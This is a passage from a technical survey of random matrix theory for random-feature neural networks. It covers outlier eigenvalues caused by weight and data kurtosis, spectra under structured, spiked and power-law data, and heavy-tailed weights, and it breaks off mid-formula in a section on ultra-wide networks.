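Take a neuron with weight vector w_i. Over random samples, its weighted sum has variance |w_i|²/n0, which is close to 1 but not equal to it. Write it as 1 + ε_i. The weights are independent with variance one, so ε_i has mean zero and variance

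(E[W⁴] − 1)/n0 = (Kurt(W) − 1)/n0,

where Kurt(W) = E[W⁴]/(E[W²])² is the kurtosis of the weight distribution. It is 3 for Gaussian weights. For weights of ±1 it is 1, the smallest possible value, because every weight vector then has exactly the same length.

Changing the variance of the input to f changes the neuron's mean output. For a centred f, a first-order expansion followed by integration by parts gives

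E[f(√(1 + ε_i)·ξ)] ≈ (ε_i/2)·E[ξf′(ξ)] = (ε_i/2)·E[f″(ξ)].

Since θ3 is the square of E[f″(ξ)]/2, the mean output of neuron i shifts by δ_i = ±√θ3·ε_i, where the ± sign is the same for all neurons. With 1000 inputs and Gaussian weights, ε_i is typically about 0.045 in size. For f(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, which has θ3 = 1/2, this shifts the mean by about 0.032, compared with an output standard deviation of 1.

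A shift of this size is invisible in any single output, but it is the same for all m samples. It therefore adds to Y a matrix whose row i is δ_i throughout. This matrix has rank one, and on its own it would give M the eigenvalue

Σ_i δ_i² ≈ n1·θ3·(Kurt(W) − 1)/n0 = θ3(Kurt(W) − 1)/ψ.

Samples also vary in length. A sample whose squared length is slightly above average shifts the outputs of all the neurons together, which adds a second rank-one matrix, this time with constant columns. The same calculation gives it the eigenvalue θ3(Kurt(X) − 1)/ψ. The stronger of the two has strength

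α = θ3κ/ψ, with κ = max(Kurt(W), Kurt(X)) − 1.

The shifts average out across neurons and samples. For Gaussian weights and inputs, Cranston and colleagues show that the overall mean of Y's entries is of order 1/n0, which is too small to produce an outlier on its own.

For Gaussian weights, α also follows from the expected product of a neuron's outputs on two samples. This product contains the term a₂²ρ², where ρ is the samples' normalised inner product. Unlike the linear term a₁²ρ, which takes both signs, this term is always positive, and ρ² averages 1/n0. Liao and Mahoney use the matrix form of this fact, in which the matrix of squared inner products is the identity plus a constant matrix with entries 1/n0, up to an error that vanishes in the limit. The constant matrix gives K an eigenvalue of a₂²m/n0. Multiplying by n1/m to pass from K to M gives a₂²/ψ = 2θ3/ψ, which is α for κ = 2.

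### Benigni and Péché's theorems

Benigni and Péché proved in 2022 when these perturbations move the largest eigenvalue. Besides the assumptions of their moment proof, they require the weights and inputs to have zero third moments. Their results cover three cases:

- If θ3 = 0, the largest eigenvalue of M converges to the edge of the bulk.
- In general, the largest eigenvalue has the same limit as that of the signal-plus-noise model with an added matrix of rank two. The two blocks of this matrix have strengths θ3(Kurt(W) − 1)/ψ and θ3(Kurt(X) − 1)/ψ.
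- If θ2 = 0 and θ1 = 1, the largest eigenvalue converges to (1 + α)(γ + α)/α when α > √γ, and to the Marchenko–Pastur edge (1 + √γ)² otherwise.

At α = √γ the formula gives (1 + √γ)², the upper edge of the bulk, so the eigenvalue separates continuously. The paper's version for general θ1 does not scale correctly when f is multiplied by a constant. It is safer to divide f by √θ1, apply the formula for θ1 = 1, and multiply the result by θ1.

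The proof uses moments of high order q, as locating the largest eigenvalue requires. In a long ring of entries of Y, neighbouring entries can share an input coordinate, which Benigni and Péché call a bridge. A bridge around a neuron contributes

E[(W²X₁² − 1)(W²X₂² − 1)] = E[W⁴] − 1,

where X₁ and X₂ come from different samples, and this is how the kurtosis enters. A ring made entirely of bridges is too rare to affect a fixed moment. Its contribution grows with q like the qth power of the outlier, however, while the contribution of the bulk grows at most like n1 times the qth power of the edge. With an outlier at 2.2, an edge at 1.73 and 1000 neurons, the outlier dominates tr M^q from q = 29 at the latest.

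An example is f(x) = (x² − 1)/√2 with φ = 0.1 and ψ = 1, so n1 = n0 and there are ten samples per neuron. Then θ1 = 1, θ2 = 0, θ3 = 1/2 and γ = 0.1. The threshold is √0.1 ≈ 0.316, and the bulk ends at 1.73. Gaussian weights give κ = 2 and α = 1, so the outlier lies at 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. If both the weights and the data are ±1, then α = 0 and there is no outlier. The table adds two intermediate weight distributions, keeping the data at ±1.

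| Distribution of the weights | kurtosis | α | predicted largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 1 | 0 | 1.73 (edge) |
| uniform | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.75 |
| ¼ ±1, ¾ Gaussian | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.98 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 1 | 2.20 |

Benigni and Péché simulated all of these except the uniform case. Their histograms show no outlier for ±1 weights, an outlier for the mixture, and an outlier further out for Gaussian weights. The bulk looks the same in each. Uniform weights, which are common in practice, are above the threshold in this example, but the outlier would be very hard to see.

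The condition α > √γ takes a simple form in terms of the matrix sizes. Substituting the definitions and squaring turns it into

n1·m > n0²/(θ3κ)².

Adding neurons or samples makes it easier for an outlier eigenvalue to emerge, and the two have interchangeable effects. Adding input dimensions makes it harder, because the lengths of the weight vectors and samples then vary less.

Other simulations by Benigni and Péché support this rule. They use the same f, with Gaussian weights, and data drawn half from ±1 and half from a Gaussian, so Kurt(W) − 1 = 2 and Kurt(X) − 1 = 1. If each rank-one matrix obeys the threshold separately, the weights should produce an outlier when n1·m/n0² exceeds 1, and the data should produce a second when this ratio exceeds 4.

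| φ | ψ | n1·m/n0² | outliers expected | outliers in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 14.3 | 2 | 2 |

The agreement on the second outlier goes beyond the theorem, which covers only the largest eigenvalue.

### When f also has a linear component

If θ2 is not zero, the bulk is no longer a Marchenko–Pastur law, but the outlier can still be located with the quantities already used for the edges. Write Y/√m as A + √α·uvᵀ, where A has the limiting bulk spectrum and u and v are unit vectors. If u and v have no special orientation relative to the singular vectors of A, a number λ above the bulk is an eigenvalue when

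α·λ·[uᵀ(λI − AAᵀ)⁻¹u]·[vᵀ(λI − AᵀA)⁻¹v] = 1.

For such u and v, each bracket is close to its average over all directions. The first is −g(λ) and the second is (1 − γ(1 + λg))/λ. Their product with λ is −s, where s = g(1 − γ(1 + λg)) is the quantity that shortened the quartic. The condition is therefore s = −1/α, and the formula for z as a function of s gives the outlier directly:

λ = (H(s) − 1)(1 − γH(s))/s at s = −1/α,

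with H(s) = (θ1 − θ2)s + θ2s/(1 + θ2s/ψ) as before. For θ2 = 0 and θ1 = 1 this reduces to (1 + α)(γ + α)/α.

As λ decreases from infinity to the edge of the bulk, s falls from 0 to the turning point. An outlier exists if −1/α lies between the turning point and 0. For example, if f has a linear share θ2 = 0.2 and the rest of its variance is in the quadratic term, with Gaussian weights and inputs and φ and ψ as before, then θ3 = 0.4 and α = 0.8. Here α exceeds its threshold of 0.53, so an outlier appears at 2.12, above the end of the bulk at 2.00.

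Benigni and Péché expected the outlier to be at the location this argument gives, but did not prove that the constant vectors in their model behave like random ones. Cranston and colleagues have since proved the location for Gaussian weights and inputs, assuming the first three derivatives of f are bounded. They find two outliers, one from the weights and one from the data. Both have the same limit because Gaussian weights and inputs have equal kurtosis.

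The linear component makes it harder for an outlier to separate. H(s) diverges at s = −ψ/θ2, and the turning point comes before that, so an outlier requires α > θ2/ψ, or

θ3κ > θ2.

For Gaussian weights and inputs, this condition means that the quadratic Hermite coefficient a₂ must be larger in absolute value than the linear one, a₁. Cranston and colleagues prove that otherwise there is no such outlier, whatever the matrix sizes. They give centred GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, as an example of a function without one.

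Centred ReLU also fails the condition, since a₂² ≈ 0.080 and a₁² = 0.25. By the formula, it could have an outlier only if the weights or inputs had a kurtosis above 1 + 2π ≈ 7.3. The proofs do not cover ReLU because it has a kink, but Cranston and colleagues saw no outliers of this kind in a simulation with a centred and normalised ReLU. With Gaussian weights and noise inputs, the large eigenvalue of a plain ReLU network therefore comes from the activation's mean, and centring should remove it without leaving a quadratic outlier.

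Even functions have no linear component to suppress the outliers. Cranston and colleagues simulated cos(1.5x), centred and scaled to variance one, with 1000 inputs, 1000 neurons and 6000 samples of Gaussian noise. Here θ3 ≈ 0.33, which gives α ≈ 0.67, above the threshold of 0.41. The formula predicts a value of 2.08 for both outliers of M, just beyond the edge at 1.98, and the simulation produced two eigenvalues close to that value. For cos(2x), θ3 falls to 0.15 and α to 0.30, below the threshold, and no outliers appear.

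### Eigenvectors and open cases

For Gaussian weights and inputs, Cranston and colleagues also describe the eigenvectors of K that belong to the two outliers. Because the outliers converge to the same value, only the plane that the eigenvectors span is well defined in the limit. It overlaps with two directions. One is the constant vector, which treats all samples alike, and the other is the vector of each sample's mean output over neurons, which for noise data depends only on the sample's length. These are the directions that the two rank-one matrices add. When θ2 = 0, the plane contains a share

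(α² − γ)/(α(1 + α))

of the squared length of each. This is zero at the threshold and equals 0.25 for the cos(1.5x) network. The authors call these outliers uninformative, because they appear even when the data are pure noise.

Several questions remain open for other distributions. Benigni and Péché show that the moments of M match those of their comparison model. This suggests that the second outliers match too, but their estimates are too coarse to prove it because the largest eigenvalue dominates the high moments. They have no result on eigenvectors. Their assumption of zero third moments also excludes skewed weights or inputs, for which the linear and quadratic parts of f can interact within a ring.

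## What changes when the data have structure?

So far we have assumed that the input coordinates are independent noise. Real data have preferred directions, clusters and correlated coordinates. To handle these, we can fix the samples and treat only the weights as random. The spectrum of the features then depends on the spectrum of the data, and θ2 determines how strong this dependence is.

### Averaging over the weights only

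Given X, each neuron draws its own weights, so the rows of Y are independent and have the same distribution. Their common second-moment matrix is the m × m matrix

P = E_w[f(wᵀX/√n0)ᵀ f(wᵀX/√n0)],

whose entry for two samples is the expected product of a neuron's outputs on them. The conjugate kernel K averages these products over n1 independent neurons, so its mean is P. If each row were a linear function of independent numbers, Marchenko and Pastur's theorem would give the spectrum of K from that of P. Louart and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for a nonlinear f.

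For Gaussian weights, P has a closed form for many activation functions. Let a and b be two samples divided by √n0, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them.

| Activation function | Entry of P for the samples a and b |
|---|---|
| ReLU | \|a\|\|b\|·(ρ·arccos(−ρ) + √(1 − ρ²))/(2π) |
| sign(x) | (2/π)·arcsin(ρ) |
| erf(x) | (2/π)·arcsin(2aᵀb/√((1 + 2\|a\|²)(1 + 2\|b\|²))) |
| cos(x) | e^(−(\|a\|² + \|b\|²)/2)·cosh(aᵀb) |

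The proof removes one neuron at a time. Let y be the row of neuron i, written as a column, and let R and R₋ be the resolvents of K with and without that neuron. A standard formula for the inverse of a matrix plus a rank-one term gives

R·y = R₋·y / (1 + yᵀR₋y/n1).

Since R₋ does not depend on y, the quadratic form yᵀR₋y should be close to its mean, tr(PR₋). For a row with dependent entries this needs a proof. Louart and colleagues show that for a fixed matrix A of norm at most one,

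Prob(|yᵀAy − tr PA|/m > t) ≤ C·exp(−c·n1·min(t, t²)),

where C and c are constants. The argument uses the fact that y is a Lipschitz function of the weights, meaning that a small change in the weights changes y by at most a proportional amount. Lipschitz functions of many independent Gaussians rarely stray far from their mean.

Every neuron's contribution is therefore divided by nearly the same number, 1 + τ. Summing over the neurons gives a fixed-point equation for τ, and then the Stieltjes transform r(z) of K:

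τ = (1/n1) tr P(P/(1 + τ) − zI)⁻¹, r(z) = (1/m) tr (P/(1 + τ) − zI)⁻¹.

Only the eigenvalues of P enter. If P = θ1·I, the result is the Marchenko–Pastur law.

The theorem requires f to be Lipschitz, as ReLU and |x| are, and the largest singular value of X/√n0 to stay bounded. The weights can be Gaussian or Lipschitz functions of Gaussians, such as uniform variables. At a fixed negative z, the mean of the entire resolvent is then within about n1^(−1/2) of the matrix (P/(1 + τ) − zI)⁻¹, so the result also covers quantities that depend on eigenvectors. *Anisotropic local law for non-separable sample covariance matrices* (2026) extends this approximation to the finest scales of z at which it can hold, again with a matrix that depends only on the first two moments of the rows.

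Louart and colleagues tested their formula on MNIST images of handwritten sevens and nines, with 784 pixels, 1024 training images and 512 neurons. They computed the training error of ridge regression on the features, which depends on both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors of K. For three Lipschitz activation functions, the prediction matched the average over 100 random networks at every ridge penalty tested. The match was slightly worse for activation functions that the theorem does not cover.

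For these more general data, the distribution of the weights can affect the bulk, whereas with independent inputs only their variance matters. As an extreme example, let n0 = m and let the samples be the coordinate vectors multiplied by √n0, so that X/√n0 is the identity matrix and Y = f(W). For f(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, the entries of Y are independent, with variance 1 for Gaussian weights, 0.4 for uniform weights and 0 for weights of ±1. The average eigenvalue of M has the same three values.

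### Nearly orthogonal samples

Fan and Wang keep the weights Gaussian and ask when P simplifies. They require every sample to have a squared length close to n0 and every pair of samples to be nearly orthogonal. Let ε be the maximum of ||x_μ|²/n0 − 1| over all samples and |x_μ·x_ν|/n0 over all pairs with μ ≠ ν. The main condition is that ε·m^(1/4) tends to zero. The largest singular value of X/√n0 and the sum Σ_μ (|x_μ|²/n0 − 1)² must also stay bounded.

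The power 1/4 comes from the quadratic term of the two-sample formula, a₂²ρ², which is at most a₂²ε² in each off-diagonal entry of P. The squares of these entries add up to at most a₂⁴ε⁴m². Dividing by m gives a bound on the mean squared eigenvalue of the matrix of quadratic terms, a₂⁴ε⁴m, and this vanishes under the condition. The quadratic terms can therefore move only a vanishing share of the eigenvalues. What remains is

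P ≈ (θ1 − θ2)·I + θ2·XᵀX/n0,

the covariance of a row in the signal-plus-noise model.

For independent noise, ε is of order √(log m/n0), so the condition holds easily. Fan and Wang show that it also holds for certain Gaussian mixtures, and for Gaussian inputs with correlated coordinates as long as no direction has much more variance than average. It holds for Lipschitz functions of independent variables too, so the input coordinates can depend on each other in complicated ways.

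Let μ0 be the limiting eigenvalue distribution of XᵀX/n0. Fan and Wang's theorem says that the eigenvalues of K converge to

μ1 = MP(m/n1) ⊠ ((θ1 − θ2) + θ2·μ0).

The formula describes two steps. The first replaces every data eigenvalue λ by θ1 − θ2 + θ2λ, which gives the spectrum of P. The second is the Marchenko–Pastur map, written ⊠, which turns the spectrum of a true covariance into that of a sample covariance. Here the neurons play the role of the samples, and the map spreads the eigenvalues more widely when there are fewer neurons per sample. In terms of Stieltjes transforms,

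r = ∫ dμ0(λ) / ((θ1 − θ2 + θ2λ)·(1 − (1 + zr)/γ) − z).

This is the single-activation case of the equations of Adlam and colleagues, with their second function r̃ eliminated.

Since the samples have squared length close to n0, the average data eigenvalue is 1. If we scale f so that θ1 = 1, the first step maps λ to 1 + θ2(λ − 1), so each eigenvalue keeps a fraction θ2 of its distance from the average. The table shows the result for a direction in which the data have no variance and for one with ten times the average variance.

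| Activation function | θ2 (with θ1 = 1) | λ = 0 becomes | λ = 10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, x | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| tanh(x) | 0.931 | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| ReLU, centred | 0.733 | 0.27 | 7.6 |
| \|x\|, centred | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The variance of K's eigenvalues shows the two steps separately. It is

θ1²·m/n1 + θ2²·Var(μ0),

where the first term comes from the finite number of neurons and the second from the data. Suppose that m = n1 and that the data eigenvalues have variance 3. With θ1 = 1, the variance for K is then 4 for a linear function, 2.6 for centred ReLU and 1 for |x|. If θ2 = 0, the bulk is a Marchenko–Pastur law for any nearly orthogonal data, so it carries no trace of their spectrum.

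Fan and Wang tested the theorem on 5000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with n0 = 3072. They centred each image, scaled all images to the same length, and passed them through a random network with five hidden layers of 10,000 neurons each. Photographs share large-scale patterns such as brightness gradients, and the images' normalised inner products ranged from about −0.5 to 0.5. Fan and Wang therefore removed the ten leading principal components, which left most of the visible detail intact and reduced the range to about ±0.2. The range for Gaussian data of the same size was about ±0.02.

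The predicted spectrum of K agreed closely with the observed one. The agreement is closer than the condition alone would suggest, because 0.2 × 5000^(1/4) is about 1.7, which is not small. However, the condition restricts the worst pair of images, whereas the error in the bulk depends on all pairs together, and most pairs have smaller inner products. When Fan and Wang kept the ten components, the prediction for K remained close at every layer, but the spectrum of the neural tangent kernel, the matrix that governs training when all the weights learn, deviated from the theory.

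### How an outlier in the data passes through the layer

The map for the bulk says nothing about single large eigenvalues of the data, although these often carry the class structure. Wang, Wu and Fan follow them through the network in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*. A simple case is

X/√n0 = Σ_i β_i·a_i b_iᵀ + Z/√n0,

where Z is Gaussian noise. Each a_i is a unit vector in input space, b_i is a unit vector with one entry per sample, and β_i is the strength of the signal. For two equally large clusters with opposite centres, b would be 1/√m for one cluster and −1/√m for the other.

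The theorem assumes Gaussian weights, θ2 > 0, and an f with a₂ = 0, which excludes the outliers that the quadratic component produces from pure noise. When θ1 = 1, a signal of strength β goes through three stages.

1. The matrix XᵀX/n0 has an outlier if β⁴ > m/n0. Its position is λ = (1 + β²)(m/n0 + β²)/β².
2. In P, this eigenvalue becomes ℓ = 1 − θ2 + θ2λ.
3. Let avg denote the average over the bulk eigenvalues t of P. Then K has an outlier if (m/n1)·avg[t²/(ℓ − t)²] < 1, and its position is ℓ·(1 + (m/n1)·avg[t/(ℓ − t)]).

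The activation function weakens the signal in the second stage by pulling ℓ towards the average, and the finite number of neurons weakens it in the third by widening the bulk. If the width n1 is much larger than the number of samples m, m/n1 is close to zero and nearly every outlier of P survives.

Wang, Wu and Fan simulated three signals at once, with 5000 samples, 15,000 inputs, 15,000 neurons and an arctan activation, for which θ2/θ1 ≈ 0.956. The bulk of the data spectrum ends at 2.49 and that of K at 3.49. Their formulas give the following values, where the overlap is the squared inner product of b with the outlier's eigenvector, so an overlap of 1 would mean that the eigenvector is exactly b.

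| Strength β | Outlier of the data | Overlap with b | Outlier of K | Overlap with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5.42 | 0.90 | 5.68 | 0.80 |
| 1.18 | 2.97 | 0.67 | 3.59 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 2.67 | 0.50 | none | – |

The strongest signal loses little after one layer, but the weakest, though visible in the data, disappears into the bulk. At these sizes, a signal's strength must exceed 0.76 to produce an outlier in the data. To produce one in K, it must exceed 1.00 if f is linear and 1.16 if θ2 = 0.5. The same loss occurs at each further random layer.

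These results follow from a more general theorem about matrices with independent rows whose quadratic forms concentrate. Louart and colleagues had shown that Y has this property. Wang, Wu and Fan show that the outliers of such a matrix depend on those of P in the same way as in the classical linear model, and that there are no others. If P has no outliers, all eigenvalues of K other than possible zeros lie close to the bulk, so the smallest eigenvalue of K stays away from zero whenever there are more neurons than samples.

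### Classes that no line separates

A signal can pass through the layer and still be useless to the readout. Cranston and colleagues study this with data modelled on XOR, a standard classification problem. Samples come from four Gaussian clusters with unit variance in each coordinate. One class has clusters centred at ±r·u₁ and the other has clusters centred at ±r·u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. Both classes have mean zero, so no linear function of the input can separate them, but the quadratic function (u₁·x)² − (u₂·x)² can.

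Each pair of opposite clusters is a signal of strength β = r·√(m/(2n0)). It can create an outlier eigenvalue of K, but the corresponding eigenvector separates the two clusters in the pair, which belong to the same class. Finding the class labels requires keeping the quadratic part of f as well.

Consider a sample from the cluster at r·u₁. Compared with pure noise, the weighted sum of neuron i is shifted by r·g_i/√n0, where g_i = w_i·u₁ is a standard Gaussian number. The shift is small, so we can expand f to second order in it. Replacing f′ and f″ by their Gaussian means, a₁ and √2·a₂, gives the quadratic equivalent

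Y ≈ f(WZ/√n0) + a₁·(r/√n0)·(g₁s₁ᵀ + g₂s₂ᵀ) + (a₂/√2)·(r²/n0)·(g₁²c₁ᵀ + g₂²c₂ᵀ).

Here g₁ = Wu₁ and g₂ = Wu₂ have one entry per neuron, and the squares are taken entry by entry. The vector s₁ is 1 on one cluster of the first class, −1 on the opposite cluster and 0 on the second class. The vector c₁ is 1 on the first class and 0 on the second, and s₂ and c₂ are defined the same way for the second class. Under the same assumptions on the weights and f as in their result for pure noise, Cranston and colleagues prove that the approximation error is negligible compared with the bulk as long as r grows no faster than m^(1/4).

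The linear term contains only the s vectors, which are orthogonal to the labels. The quadratic term contains the c vectors, and the label vector is c₁ − c₂. Its strength also follows from P. On average, ρ² is larger by r⁴/n0² for two samples of the same class than for two samples of different classes. With θ1 = 1, this adds to P an eigenvalue of

a₂²r⁴m/(2n0²) = θ3·r⁴m/n0²

in the direction of the labels. In the proportional limit with a fixed r, it shrinks like 1/n0, and the labels vanish from the outliers.

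The baseline simulation uses m = 5000, n0 = n1 = 15,000, r² = 36 and a centred and scaled ReLU. Two outliers appear at almost the same place, as predicted. Plotting the samples by their coordinates in the two corresponding eigenvectors gives four separate clouds in the XOR arrangement, and no straight line divides the classes. By the formula above, the label eigenvalue is 0.003. It would need to exceed about 1.06 to produce an outlier, which would require r² of about 640.

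When Cranston and colleagues raised r² to 1225, the label eigenvalue became 3.9. Two eigenvalues near 153 still corresponded to the pairs of opposite clusters. Two more outliers appeared below them, and the eigenvector of the fourth-largest eigenvalue separated the classes. Along u₁, the clusters of the first class are already 12 standard deviations apart at r² = 36, so the difficulty comes from the random features, not from overlap between the clusters.

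Increasing r is one of three ways to make the labels visible. The table lists the four regimes that Cranston and colleagues analyse.

| Regime | r² | Samples | Weights | Outlier aligned with the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | fixed | m proportional to n0 | random | no |
| Strong signal | grows like √m | m proportional to n0 | random | yes |
| Spiked weights | fixed | m proportional to n0 | random plus a rank-one matrix | yes |
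| Many samples | fixed | m proportional to n0² | random | yes |

In the last three regimes, the alignment also requires the relevant strengths to exceed a threshold. The rank-one matrix in the third regime is an idealised stand-in for what training does to the weights. The theorem allows it to point exactly along u₂, a direction the neurons would otherwise have to learn. In the fourth, the label eigenvalue can stay of order one because m/n0² no longer vanishes. The example has 150 input dimensions, 15,000 samples and 20,000 neurons, and the labels are visible at r² = 6.25.

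All three ways fail if a₂ = 0, because the quadratic term of the equivalent is then zero and a cubic term cannot replace it. The cube of the shift has opposite signs on opposite clusters, so, like the linear term, it distinguishes clusters within a class. The fourth power has the same sign on both, but its effect is too small in the strong-signal regime. Cranston and colleagues confirmed this with tanh, which is odd and therefore has a₂ = 0. At r² = 625, two large outliers separated the four clusters and none separated the classes. With a function close to |x|, which has a large quadratic component, the classes did separate at the same r² and sizes.

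The effect of the quadratic component depends more on the number of directions in which the classes differ than on the component's size. Louart and colleagues consider two Gaussian classes with mean zero and the same total variance. In the first class, half of the coordinates have variance 1 and the other half have variance 4. In the second class, these variances are swapped. The classes therefore differ in every coordinate, and the average of ρ² differs between same-class and different-class pairs by an amount of order 1/n0. This difference creates an eigenvalue of order one in P, even without a strong signal.

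They used f(x) = 1 − x²/2 with 256 inputs, 512 neurons and 1024 samples. Working out the averages for these sizes gives a label eigenvalue of

2.25·(E[W⁴] − 1),

with the same dependence on the weights as the outliers from pure noise. It is 4.5 for Gaussian weights and zero for weights of ±1. In the simulations, the test error with ±1 weights was always worse than predicting zero for every sample. Gaussian weights did better than that, and weights from a heavier-tailed Student distribution with E[W⁴] = 5 did much better still. Kurtosis, which in pure noise only produces uninformative outliers, helps the readout here.

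### Data with a power-law spectrum

In many datasets, the covariance eigenvalues fall off steadily, roughly as j^(−α) for the jth largest, with no clear division into a bulk and a few outliers. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, study what a random layer does to such data when α > 1.

The near-orthogonality condition fails badly here. For α = 1.31 and 20,000 inputs, the first ten directions account for about 60% of the variance. The normalised inner product of two samples is typically about 0.3, and increasing the number of inputs does not reduce it. The higher Hermite components of f therefore no longer act as noise.

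Paquette and colleagues fix the weights and average over Gaussian data, which amounts to having infinitely many samples. They prove that for a polynomial f of degree p, the jth eigenvalue of the expected feature covariance, divided by n1, is of order

(log^(p−1)(j + 1)/j)^α

with high probability. This holds with matching upper and lower bounds for all j up to about n1/log^(p+1)(n1). For the remaining eigenvalues the bounds differ by powers of log j. The features thus inherit the exponent α from the data, and the activation function changes the decay only by a logarithmic factor.

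The logarithm comes from counting pairs of input coordinates. If f(x) = x², a neuron's output is a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates, and the product of coordinates a and b has a variance of order (ab)^(−α). The number of pairs with ab ≤ N is about N·log N (the exact count is 482 for N = 100). The jth largest variance therefore belongs to a pair with ab of order j/log j, so it is of order (log j/j)^α. Products of p coordinates contribute p − 1 logarithms in the same way.

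The remaining step is to show that the random weights preserve this decay. In the linear case, Paquette and colleagues split the input directions into the first k, with k of order n1/log n1, and the rest. On the first k, the random weight matrix multiplies each eigenvalue by a factor between 1/2 and 3/2. They divide the rest into blocks that double in size and show that together these blocks add at most a constant times k^(−α). For higher powers, products of coordinates replace single coordinates.

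Products of input coordinates also let the power law extend over more eigenvalues. With 1000 inputs and 20,000 neurons, a linear layer has at most 1000 nonzero eigenvalues. But 1000 coordinates have about 500,000 distinct pairwise products, so for f(x) = x² the power law can continue across all 20,000 eigenvalues. The theorem requires n0 to be at least n1^(1/p+ε) for some ε > 0, so a higher degree p allows a wider layer for the same number of inputs.

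The function x² minus its mean has θ2 = 0. With nearly orthogonal data, the bulk of its feature spectrum is the same as for pure noise, but with power-law data, the feature spectrum has the same exponent α as the data. So θ2 reliably indicates how much of the data spectrum is preserved only when no small group of directions dominates the data.

The logarithmic factor is noticeable at realistic sizes. Paquette and colleagues computed the spectrum for α = 1.31 and fitted a power law to the 11th to 200th eigenvalues. For x², x³ and the third Hermite polynomial, the fitted exponents were between 1.06 and 1.17. Anyone who measured only these slopes would wrongly conclude that the layer had changed the exponent.

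The proof covers only polynomials, because each Hermite component of a general f brings its own logarithmic factor and nobody has yet controlled their sum. In numerical experiments with ReLU and the step function, the larger eigenvalues also decayed like j^(−α). The smaller ones lay above this power law, but by less as the width grew from 1000 to 10,000.

Paquette and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian data with 60,000 CIFAR-10 images that had the same covariance, using 3000 neurons. For ReLU, the two spectra agreed to within a few percent, so the covariance of the images accounts for nearly all of the spectrum, even though photographs are far from Gaussian. For x³, the spectrum of the images was up to 30% higher but decayed in the same way. The case α < 1 needs a different analysis because the total variance then grows with the number of inputs.

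## What changes with heavy-tailed weights, much wider networks or much larger samples?

In the proportional limit with independent inputs, the bulk of the spectrum depends on the weights only through their variance. This result does not cover weights with infinite variance or networks whose sizes grow at different rates.

### Heavy-tailed and sparse weights

The weights of large trained networks often do not look Gaussian, and heavy-tailed distributions may describe them better. Guionnet and Piccolo (2025), in *Global Law of Conjugate Kernel Random Matrices with Heavy-Tailed Weights*, therefore study Y = f(WX) with independent heavy-tailed weights and light-tailed data. There is no factor 1/√n0 because the weights themselves shrink with n0. They assume that the weights are symmetric and that n0·log E[e^(iλW)] converges, uniformly in λ, to some function Φ(λ). Two families satisfy this:

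- **Stable weights.** W = n0^(−1/α)·A, where A has a symmetric α-stable distribution with 0 < α < 2. The probability that |A| exceeds t falls off like t^(−α), so the variance is infinite. The tails get heavier as the tail index α decreases.
- **Sparse weights.** Each weight is nonzero with probability q/n0, so a neuron has q nonzero weights on average.

The function f must be smooth, bounded, odd and square-integrable. Square-integrability formally excludes tanh, which Guionnet and Piccolo list as an example, and arctan, because neither decays to zero. This gap seems harmless, because changing a bounded f far from the origin alters few entries of Y, each by a bounded amount, and so barely changes the bulk of the spectrum.

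The earlier moment proofs fail here because the weights have no higher moments. Guionnet and Piccolo instead write f as a Fourier integral, so the weights enter only through averages of e^(iλW), which always exist. They prove that every moment of M converges to a finite limit. For sparse weights, and for stable weights with Gaussian data, these limits determine a unique limiting distribution, which depends on the whole function f, on Φ and on the distribution of the inputs.

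Sparse weights show why θ1 and θ2 no longer suffice. Two neurons share an input with probability of about q²/n0. Their outputs are independent if they share none, and have a correlation of order one if they share one. In the basic model, every pair of neurons has a correlation of order 1/√n0. In both cases, these correlations add a term of order n1/n0 to the mean squared eigenvalue. But the higher Hermite components of f enter through powers of the correlation, so they are negligible only when all correlations are small.

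With stable weights and Gaussian data, the weighted sum of neuron i has variance Σ_k W(i,k)². A few large terms dominate this variance, so it differs from neuron to neuron even in the limit, and each neuron in effect has its own θ1.

A heavy-tailed matrix normally has a heavy-tailed spectrum, because a single huge entry produces a huge eigenvalue. A bounded activation f prevents this because no entry of Y can exceed the supremum of |f| in absolute value. The average eigenvalue of M is therefore at most the supremum of f², which is π²/4 ≈ 2.47 for arctan. All the limiting moments are finite, so the share of eigenvalues above t falls faster than any inverse power of t.

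Guionnet and Piccolo nevertheless conjecture that the limiting distribution has unbounded support. A simple argument supports this for sparse weights. Suppose n0 = n1, q = 0.5 and the nonzero weights are ±1. About 0.3% of the input coordinates then feed exactly three neurons, none of which has any other input. Since f is odd, these three neurons have the same output up to sign, so one combination of them has three times the variance of a single neuron. Groups of every size occur in a fixed proportion as the network grows, so their large eigenvalues belong to the bulk.

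Guionnet and Piccolo ran simulations with the arctan activation, 10,000 Gaussian samples, 10,000 inputs and 6,500 neurons, varying α up to 2. The eigenvalues spread widely for small α and became more concentrated as α increased. At α = 2 the weights are Gaussian with variance 2, so the quartic equation applies again, with f(√2·x) in place of f.

The extreme case α → 0 shows where the spread comes from. The number of a neuron's weights above any fixed size then follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and the largest weight is much larger than the others. About 37% of the neurons have no large weight and an output near zero. The rest have outputs near ±π/2, with a sign that depends only on the input coordinate with the largest weight. Neurons that share this coordinate duplicate each other. At the sizes of the simulation, this would leave nearly half of the eigenvalues close to zero, and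 the largest groups of duplicates would produce the largest eigenvalues.

### Networks much wider than the sample

In the ultra-wide regime, the weights are Gaussian again and n1/m goes to infinity while n0 stays proportional to m. K then converges to its mean P, and only the small difference K − P remains random.

For pure noise of variance one, P is the identity. The Marchenko–Pastur edges of K are (1 ± √(m/n1))², or about 1 ± 2√(m/n1). The eigenvalues of √(n1/m)·(K − I) therefore fill the interval from −2 to 2. Their density approaches the semicircle law, √(4 − x²)/(2π).

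For a network with θ1 = 1 and nearly orthogonal samples, Wang and Zhu prove that the eigenvalues of √(n1/m)·(K − P) converge to the deformed semicircle law

μ_s ⊠ ((1 − θ2) + θ2·μ0),

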